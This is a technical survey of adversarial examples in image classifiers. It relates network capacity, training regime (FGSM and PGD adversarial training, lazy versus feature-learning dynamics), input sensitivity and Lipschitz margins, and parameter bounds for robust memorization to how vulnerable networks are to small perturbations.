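# Network capacity, training regime and vulnerability to adversarial examples

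## What adversarial training asks a network to fit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. The standard defence is adversarial training, which alters the training inputs in the same way and fits the network to them under their correct labels. It helps only in part, and it is harder than training on ordinary data. One explanation is the size of the network and another is the way it is trained, and the two are easy to confuse.

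Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Width is the number of units in the widest hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They used optimization to search for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so random changes do far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.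 Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen against a particular model, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. In the l∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, while in the l2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly use an l∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing every one by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.7.

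Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robust training as one formula:

minimize over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the correct label y. The attacker solves the inner maximization with the weights fixed, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that minimize the robust loss. Standard training is the same problem with ε = 0. If the robust loss came close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

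Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### From one attack step to one training step

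The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximates the inner maximum in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the network on x, differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and uses only the sign of each derivative to move each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the worst possible l∞ perturbation of size ε. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, FGSM shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84, because every pixel change pushes the score the same way. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.28. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and at ε = 0.25 its error rose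 to 99%.

In a deeper network the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so a single long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST; on CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. They started each run from a random point in the allowed region. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses and no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find a much higher loss, but, as they acknowledged,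 it does not rule out an isolated point that has one.

One update of adversarial training then goes as follows. Take a batch of examples. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each example. Then hold the perturbed inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary descent step. Discard the perturbed inputs, because the next update needs new ones that fit the new weights. With seven attack steps, each update costs about eight gradient computations instead of one. (The earlier recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues was milder: they gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on their FGSM versions.)

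The network therefore has to fit n balls of radius ε, rather than n points plus some extra points. It trains on samples from these balls, and the samples move whenever the network changes.

### Three questions inside "hard to learn"

A small example in the plane shows what the balls add. Put one positive example at (0, 1) and two negative examples at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. Now set an l2 budget of ε = 0.8, so that each point stands for a disc of that radius. The discs do not overlap, yet no straight line separates them: it would have to keep the whole strip between the two negative discs on the negative side, and the positive disc dips into that strip. A V-shaped boundary, x₂ = 2|x₁| − 1.5, does the job and stays about 1.12 away from all three centres. A linear model cannot produce it. A ReLU network with four hidden units can:

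f(x) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(−x₁) + 1.5

Mądry and colleagues drew a picture of this kind, with squares in place of discs because they used the l∞ norm.

How much the decision boundary must bend depends on how large the balls are relative to the gaps between classes. Let s be half the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples, and ρ = ε / s. In the plane example, s is about 1.12 and ρ is about 0.72. A straight line would have been enough for any ρ below about 0.45. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) state their results in terms of ρ because rescaling the whole dataset changes ε and s together and leaves the difficulty unchanged. They use the term robust memorization for a network giving the correct label on the entire ball around every training example. No classifier can do this when ρ is above 1, because some balls with different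 labels overlap. At exactly 1 the balls touch, and no continuous function can do it.

Real image sets are below that limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with another label. The minimum was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, which gives ρ ≈ 0.29 at the usual budget. On MNIST it was 0.737, so ρ is about 0.27 at a budget of 0.1 but 0.81 at the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Two other image sets contained a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, which had to be removed first. Yang and colleagues also proved that whenever the classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, namely one that assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest.

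That result removes one excuse, overlapping classes, and leaves three separate questions open.

**Whether a network can fit the perturbed training examples depends on its capacity**, the range of functions it can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate a function that resists perturbation arbitrarily closely, while a linear model cannot stay constant around its training points and still give them different outputs. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that roughly n times d parameters (examples times input dimensions, up to logarithmic factors) are enough to fit the perturbed training examples when ρ is below one half.

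Even if a network can represent the V, gradient descent may never reach it. Mądry and colleagues justified their update with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the derivative of a maximum. They inferred from it that the gradient at a worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the robust loss, though they knew that ReLU networks and approximate attacks violate the theorem's conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accordingly treats adversarial training as a heuristic that works well in practice. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) then showed by counterexample that the inference can fail even with an exact attack. It can fail when two points in the same ball share the highest loss and the weight change that lowers the loss at one raises it at the other. The attack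 returns only one of the points, so the update lowers the loss there but raises the robust loss, however small the learning rate. The damage seems limited in practice. PGD training still beat the paper's corrected method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a common rescaling of each layer's outputs), and Latorre and colleagues could not explain why.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that adversarial training can fail even when the model can represent a robust classifier. It studies a linear classifier on data with some robust and some non-robust features, where the attacker and trainer alternate, each playing the best response to the other. This process may never converge, although the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium and that equilibrium is robust.

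A classifier that fits the training discs may still fail on new inputs. The V satisfies all three discs, but it labels the point (0, −1) positive, where the horizontal line would have labelled it negative, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images while robust error on test images stays large. They also proved that the network size needed for low robust test error can grow exponentially with d in the worst case, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and the perturbation budget is tiny. Yang and colleagues are more hopeful. They attribute the gap to training methods that generalize poorly, and found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrows it for some of these methods. Both can be right, because a robust classifier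 may exist as a mathematical function but be too complicated for any network of practical size, and current training may also fall short of what such networks could do.

A high robust loss on the training set suggests that the network has too little capacity or was poorly optimized, but the loss alone is not enough to determine which. A low robust training loss with poor robust test accuracy suggests that the network's robustness generalizes poorly, provided the attack used in training was strong.

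### What "training regime" means

That proviso matters because of the first of two uses of "training regime" in this literature. Mądry and colleagues use the phrase for the kind of examples that the network trains on: natural (unperturbed), FGSM or PGD. For their wider CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, they report these accuracies on test images:

| Training examples | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
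|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples (middle row) classifies them more accurately than clean images, but PGD fools it every time. Testing it with FGSM alone would have made it look robust. FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognize them without becoming robust to others.

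In theoretical work the phrase refers to the dynamics of training, that is, how far the weights travel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared a network h(w) with its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

where Dh(w₀) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights, though not in the input. Training is lazy when the network and the approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. The weights barely move, and the network learns only how to combine features that it had at random initialization. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features themselves change. Chizat and colleagues traced laziness to the scale of the model: multiply the output by a large factor, starting from an output of zero, and tiny weight changes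 are enough to fit the data. Great width often has the same effect. The split is a coarse one, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning has more varieties than two labels can capture.

The two senses are independent, so a network can train on PGD examples and still be lazy. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) formalized this combination for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units. They count a network as lazy if each hidden unit's incoming weights stay within C/√m of their starting values, where C is a constant. They proved that, for a certain range of widths, a single small gradient step on the input is enough to change such a network's answer. The proof depends only on where the weights end up, so it also covers adversarially trained networks whose weights stay that close to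 their starting values. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites this result as a reason for theorists to study adversarial training outside the lazy regime, where the mathematics is much harder.

The length of training is a further condition that neither use of the phrase covers. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their adversarially trained network's error on clean validation images had levelled off while its error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. This choice can matter a good deal, because robust accuracy on test data sometimes falls while the robust loss on training data is still improving, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

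## Sensitivity to the input and how it relates to vulnerability

A perturbation changes a network's prediction only if it raises another class's score above the correct one's. How easily this happens depends on how steeply the scores change with the input and how much higher the correct class scored to begin with. Many studies measure only the steepness, which can make a network look more or less vulnerable than it is.

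### Gradients, Lipschitz constants and margins

A classifier computes a score fₖ(x) for every class k and chooses the class with the highest score. The input gradient of a score lists its derivatives with respect to each pixel value, so it describes how the score changes very close to x. Stacking the gradients of all the scores gives a matrix, the input-output Jacobian.

The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity over larger distances. It is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L × r. A global constant holds for all pairs of inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs inside a stated ball around one point. The robustness margin is the distance from an input x to the nearest point that the network classifies differently.

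The score gap connects these quantities. For an input x with correct label y, it is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

g(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of fⱼ(x)

Suppose that inside the ball of radius ε around x the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then every perturbation δ within the budget satisfies

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L·ε

and if g(x) is larger than L·ε, the network gives the correct label on the whole ball. With a global constant the same step shows that the margin is at least g(x)/L, which is the form that von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use. If one knows only that each separate score has Lipschitz constant K, then L can be as large as 2K, because the correct score may fall while a rival rises.

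This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be robust. Its main use is in certification. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and counts the test images whose gap is large enough for the guarantee. The share of such images is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method, so researchers use estimates.

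### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift every pixel value by 0.0314 in the direction that raises the score. Each shift adds 0.000314, for a total of 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96. If the signs of the shifts are random, the typical total change is only √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017. The worst perturbation therefore changes the score about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as much as a typical random one with the same change per pixel. If the score must rise by 0.5 to change an image's label, the attacker can always change it, but random noise almost never will.

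Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Engineers choose ReLU units because nearly linear functions are easy to optimize, and they tune older sigmoid networks to stay in their nearly linear range for the same reason. In a linear model, changing each input by ε can shift the output by up to ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs, d. The shift therefore grows with d, while the change to each pixel stays invisible.

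"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Its main evidence was that FGSM, an attack that treats the network as linear, works on nonlinear networks. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of one MNIST network to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Training on random noise of the same size per pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. This difference is expected if random shifts mostly cancel out.

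The account relies on two assumptions, and both have limits. One is that the network is close to linear across the whole ball. Such a network would withstand PGD if it withstood FGSM. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues withstood FGSM but not PGD, so it cannot be close to linear across the ball. Networks may be close to linear after standard training, but adversarial training can remove this linearity without removing the vulnerability.

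The other assumption, that the typical weight stays the same size as the input grows, does not hold, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out. Engineers usually draw the initial weights of a unit with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. A typical weight then shrinks like 1/√d, and the worst shift grows like d × 1/√d = √d. In the example above, doubling the height and width of the image gives 12,288 inputs and halves the typical weight from 0.01 to 0.005. The worst shift then doubles to 1.9, rather than rising fourfold to 3.9 as it would if the weights stayed at 0.01.

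Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this argument from one unit to deep networks. To first order, an l∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient (its l1 norm), and an l2 attack raises it by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. They proved that in a ReLU network at initialization this l1 norm grows like √d, almost regardless of the architecture. The proof assumes that:

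- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the units form layers, and weights in different layers are independent;
- weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and the weights of one unit are uncorrelated;
- every pixel connects to the output through the same pattern of path sizes, which holds for fully connected networks and nearly holds for convolutional ones.

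The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Training also breaks the assumptions about the weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the result applies to trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with equal parameter counts at each size. After training, the average l1 norm of the gradient still rose linearly with √d, as did vulnerability, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger PGD training weakened the trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

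The enlarged images contain no new information, so the larger dimension does not by itself make the task less robust. A linear model could split each old weight evenly among the four copies of a pixel and keep exactly the same scores and the same worst shift of 0.96. This would require the weights to shrink like 1/d, but the usual initialization makes them shrink like 1/√d. In a second experiment with real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, PGD training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original images than on reduced copies, so the extra pixels helped once training controlled the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images.

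Across their CIFAR-10 networks, vulnerability was almost a function of the average gradient norm, whatever the training method. This strongly supports the first-order view, but the comparison used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. At the larger budget, the first-order approximation at x has to hold over a much larger region.

### Cases where the measures disagree

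Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten makes every score gradient and Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but it does not change the network's labels or its margins in input space. Von Berg and colleagues therefore consider the raw Lipschitz constant of the scores uninformative about a classifier. They divide the gap between class scores by this constant, which cancels the factor of ten.

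Multiplying the scores by ten raises the score gradient tenfold but shrinks the loss gradient. With two classes and a gap of 2 between their scores, the usual logarithmic loss has a slope of about 0.12 with respect to the gap. After the multiplication the gap is 20, and the slope with respect to the original gap is about 0.00000002, smaller by a factor of nearly six million. The network is exactly as vulnerable as before, but someone who looked only at the loss gradient would think it had become extremely robust.

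A designer can also flatten the loss surface deliberately, for example by adding a step that rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network processes it. The output is then constant except where a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no direction in which to perturb the input. A perturbation that pushes enough pixels across their thresholds still changes the label. The Lipschitz constant is infinite because the output jumps at the thresholds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work by Athalye and colleagues, who used differentiable approximations to break defences that hid the gradient.

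A steep region far from the input causes the opposite error, making the guaranteed margin too small. Suppose a score depends on a single input x, changes sign at 0, and rises with slope 1 up to x = 10 and slope 100 beyond it. At x = 3, the score and the margin are both 3. The global Lipschitz constant is 100, which guarantees a margin of only 3/100 = 0.03. The local constant within distance 3 of the point is 1, which gives the true margin of 3.

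How much this matters in practice depends on where trained networks are steep. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small ReLU classifier on three overlapping classes in a plane, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The largest Jacobian norm they found was 144, compared with 136 at the steepest training point, and the function was steepest near the decision boundary. In this example, the network was therefore steep where steepness makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. The same check isn't feasible for an image classifier because its input has too many dimensions to sample densely.

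### Sensitivity in trained networks

Researchers first took an interest in sensitivity as a clue to ordinary generalization. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied thousands of fully connected networks, including 2,160 that fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. They measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. If one adds tiny random noise with variance v to each pixel, the expected squared change in the output is v times the squared norm.

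On four image datasets, networks with smaller Jacobians had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The pattern also held when Novak and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Networks were more sensitive when trained on random labels instead of true labels, and when trained on the full batch instead of small batches. The network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, so high capacity does not have to make a network very sensitive to its input.

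A network's sensitivity also depends on where the input lies, and is lower near the training data than elsewhere. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of an MNIST network along ellipses through its input space. On an ellipse through three training images, the norm dropped sharply near each image, while on random ellipses it stayed roughly constant.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the correlation to convolutional networks and reported that sensitivity predicts test loss before training begins. None of this is direct evidence about adversarial examples, as Novak and colleagues stress, because they measured the response to random noise and accuracy on ordinary images. The measure is also unreliable for single images. The images with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had Jacobians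 many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This can happen because a network that is confidently wrong about an image may give nearly the same probabilities for slightly different inputs.

Khromov and Singh later tracked sensitivity during training by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. Their lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm on the training data, and their upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. On a small one-dimensional dataset modelled on MNIST, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds ended up about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The lower bound is probably more realistic. When they searched mixtures of the 1,000 images with the steepest responses in a smaller network of the same family, the Jacobian norms less than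 doubled.

Part of this growth may come from the network scaling up its outputs. Doing so keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss, so the weights can grow for a long time without changing any label. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists unbounded growth near zero training loss among the subjects its theory covers. But Khromov and Singh found similar growth with a squared loss, which does not keep falling as outputs get larger, so the choice of loss cannot fully explain the growth.

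Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, over the course of training, the loss gradient shrank on training images and grew on test images. Both can happen because the loss gradient is the score Jacobian weighted by the network's prediction errors. Those errors almost vanish on images that the network has fitted, and so does the loss gradient, even if the scores are steep. On test images the errors may remain, and steep scores can then produce a large loss gradient.

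Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. The networks' Lipschitz bounds rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training labels, then fell. The test loss peaked at about the same width. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak for convolutional and residual networks. When Khromov and Singh shuffled some of the labels, the peak moved to larger networks, and very wide networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. Apparently, a network with barely enough capacity can fit every training point only by learning a function that changes sharply, while extra capacity lets it fit the same points with a smoother function.

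A Lipschitz constant can fall merely because the outputs have shrunk, so it is useful to measure the margin directly as well. Von Berg and colleagues, whose theory extends the "law of robustness" relating smooth fitting to parameter count, trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They recorded the smallest l2 perturbation with which an attack changed each label. The average rose with width and then levelled off. It also rose in networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and therefore uninformative. However, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, and a higher average does not show how many images have a margin larger than ε.

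### How far apart real image classes are

All these measurements leave open whether a network has to be sensitive in order to be accurate. If two classes nearly touch, any accurate classifier must change its answer over a very short distance. The l∞ separations that Yang and colleagues measured, here for all four of their datasets, are wider than that:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within training set | Closest test–training pair | ρ for training set |
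|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

With the duplicates and noisy images left out, ρ is below 1 in every case. The robust classifier that Yang and colleagues derived from such separation is also smooth. Suppose that classes are at least 2r apart, and give class i the score

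fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to class i) / r

with the lowest score winning. Moving x by some distance cannot change its distance to a class by more than that, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An image in class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for any other class. A perturbation of size r can raise the first score to 1 at most and lower the others to 1 at worst, so for any smaller perturbation the correct class still wins. The sensitivity this requires depends only on how far apart the classes are.

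Existing networks are much more sensitive than that, and how sensitive depends on how they were trained. Yang and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways. For each test image they searched the ball of radius 0.031 for the largest ratio of output change to input change, and they averaged the results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average local Lipschitz estimate |
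|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES (strongest setting) | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the loss gradient, and TRADES penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. With the same images and architecture, the estimated sensitivity differs across training methods by a factor of more than 30, which is hard to explain if the data determine sensitivity. Smoothness alone does not determine robustness, however. Adversarial training has twice the robust accuracy of gradient regularization, although their estimates are almost equal. Yang and colleagues did not divide the estimate by the score gap, so differences in output scale may explain part of the pattern.

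If the classes allow a classifier to be both smooth and accurate, the sensitivity of real networks must come from too little capacity, too few training examples, or the way training selects among the functions that fit. Yang and colleagues argued that capacity is not the obstacle on these datasets. They trained standard architectures with the test images included and reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This shows that such a network can represent a function that is robust around all of those images, but not that anyone could find the function from the training images alone or that it would hold up on a fresh test set.

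Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, object that datasets may look separated only because they are small. They note that some cats look like dogs, even if few such pictures end up in a benchmark. The smallest distance between classes can only shrink as a dataset grows, so 0.212 for the CIFAR-10 training set is an upper bound on the distance between the underlying classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation for the whole distribution. They reply that near-identical pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up between the test and training images, and that misclassifying a few rare images would matter little.

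Dohmatob and Bietti also show that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited, noise-free data. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian and the network predicts a quadratic function xᵀBx plus a constant. A network with m quadratic hidden units, trained by gradient descent, learns the m largest eigenvalues of B. Let q be the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that those m account for. The network's test error, relative to always predicting zero, tends to 1 − q, and its mean squared input gradient, relative to that of the true function, tends to q. Every reduction in relative error therefore comes with an equal increase in relative sensitivity. Lazy training can add further sensitivity, left over from the random initial weights. The example shows that accuracy can require sensitivity, but here the sensitivity comes from the target function itself, which varies continuously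 and has no gap between classes where a smoother function could change value. The result limits the argument from separation to problems that have such a gap, but it doesn't show that image classification lacks one.

The separation between classes may also be due to the choice of distance. Two images are far apart in l∞ if a single pixel value differs a lot, so even pictures of the same object may pass the test. To check this, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random. The randomly labelled classes were closer together than the real ones, so the separation does reflect the classes to some extent.

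Perhaps the most practical difficulty is that the smooth classifier in the proof uses the distance to each entire class, including images nobody has collected. A learner has only the training examples and must guess the rest. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* similarly argues that robust classifiers that generalize may well exist but are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

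## The size needed to fit perturbed training examples

An ordinary training set takes surprisingly few parameters to memorize. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed ReLU networks that fit any n labelled points with about √n parameters, provided the points are not too close together. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √n is about 224. The number cannot fall much further, because a family of networks with p parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most about p² points. ("About" hides constant factors and logarithms, here and in the bounds below.)

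With two classes and arbitrary labels, 50,000 labels carry 50,000 bits, so each of the 224 parameters in such a small network must hold about 224 bits, seven times the usual 32. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with so few parameters needs weights this long. The 224 parameters also exclude the connections to the input. A single hidden unit connected to a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights.

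Fitting balls around the training points can take more parameters than fitting the points alone. Kim and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters needed for robust memorization, for every ratio ρ = ε / s between 0 and 1, mainly in the l2 norm. Rescaling the data does not change the size of the network needed. If f fits the balls of radius ε around the points xᵢ, then f(x/c) fits the balls of radius cε around the points cxᵢ, and dividing the first layer's weights by c turns f(x) into f(x/c).

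When ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, which takes about √n plus those for the input connections. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this threshold is 0.00000007. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √3,072 ≈ 55 apart, so s is at most 28 and the perturbation budget is at most 0.000002. One brightness step in a stored image is about 2,000 times larger, so with these values of n and d, robustness requires no extra parameters only when the changes are too small for an image file to record.

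### Why the first layer has to be wide

For larger ρ, Kim and colleagues proved that some datasets of n points require at least about

(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √n

parameters. The part multiplied by d counts the weights of the first hidden layer, and the part multiplied by √n comes from counting labellings.

A first layer of m units computes m weighted sums of the d input coordinates. If m is smaller than d, many different inputs produce the same sums, and the network gives those inputs the same output, however many later layers it has. A robust fit is therefore impossible if points in two differently labelled balls produce the same sums.

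To see when this must happen, put one point at the origin with label 1, and d points with label 2 at distance 1 along each axis. Half the smallest distance between the classes is s = 1/2, so every ball has radius ρ/2. Subtracting a point in the ball around the origin from a point in the ball around the axis point eⱼ can give any vector within ρ of eⱼ. None of these differences may lie in the null space of the first layer, which is the set of directions that leave all m sums unchanged and has at least d − m dimensions. The squared distances from the d axis points to this null space add up to at most m, so at least one axis point is within √(m/d) of it. A robust fit therefore needs ρ ≤ √(m/d), or

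m ≥ ρ² · d

When the number of points n is less than d + 1, only n − 1 axes can have a point on them, and the bound becomes ρ² · (n − 1).

Without perturbations, one hidden unit is enough to fit the same dataset, because the coordinates sum to 0 at the origin and 1 at every other point. That unit keeps working until ρ reaches 1/√d, about 0.018 for d = 3,072, when the balls of both classes first touch the plane where the coordinates sum to 1/2. At ρ = 0.1 the bound is 31 units. At ρ = 0.5 it is 768 units, and since each has 3,072 incoming weights, the first layer alone needs about 2.4 million weights.

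### Labels that a ball carries with it

The √n part of the bound uses the fact that a large ball fixes the labels of points far from its centre. Suppose we want a network to label the three axis points e₁, e₂ and e₃ as +, − and +. We can place one training example at (1, −1, 1) with label + and another at (−1, 1, −1) with label −. The two are 2√3 apart, so s = √3. The positive example is √2 from both e₁ and e₃, and the negative example is √2 from e₂. If ε is at least √2, meaning ρ is at least √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, the balls around the examples contain all three axis points, so a network that fits the perturbed examples must give those points the labels we want.

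Any other choice of three labels works the same way if the signs of the two examples are adjusted to match. Two training examples can therefore force any choice of labels at three points, or at k points once ρ is at least √((k − 1)/k). Repeating the arrangement at n/2 distant locations gives kn/2 points on which the family of networks must be able to produce every labelling. Since a family with p parameters can do this for at most about p² points, p must be at least about √(kn), where k is roughly 1/(1 − ρ²).

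The construction has no more axes to use once k = d, so its bound cannot exceed √(nd). Li and colleagues had proved the same bound for ρ close enough to 1, and Kim and colleagues showed that ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/d) (0.9998 for CIFAR-10) is close enough. Even at such ρ, the bound for CIFAR-10 is only about 12,400, far below the millions of weights in the first layer. Counting labellings matters more when n is vastly larger than d.

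### How many parameters are enough

The matching constructions of Kim and colleagues begin by projecting the data onto m perpendicular directions. A ball keeps its radius under such a projection, while the distance between classes shrinks. For a well-chosen projection it shrinks by a factor of about √(m/d), and the projected balls stay apart as long as

ρ ≤ (2/5) · √(m/d)

Solving for m gives 6.25 · ρ² · d, which has the same form as the lower bound. At ρ = 0.1, this is 192 directions, compared with a minimum of 31. The value of m must also exceed some multiple of log n.

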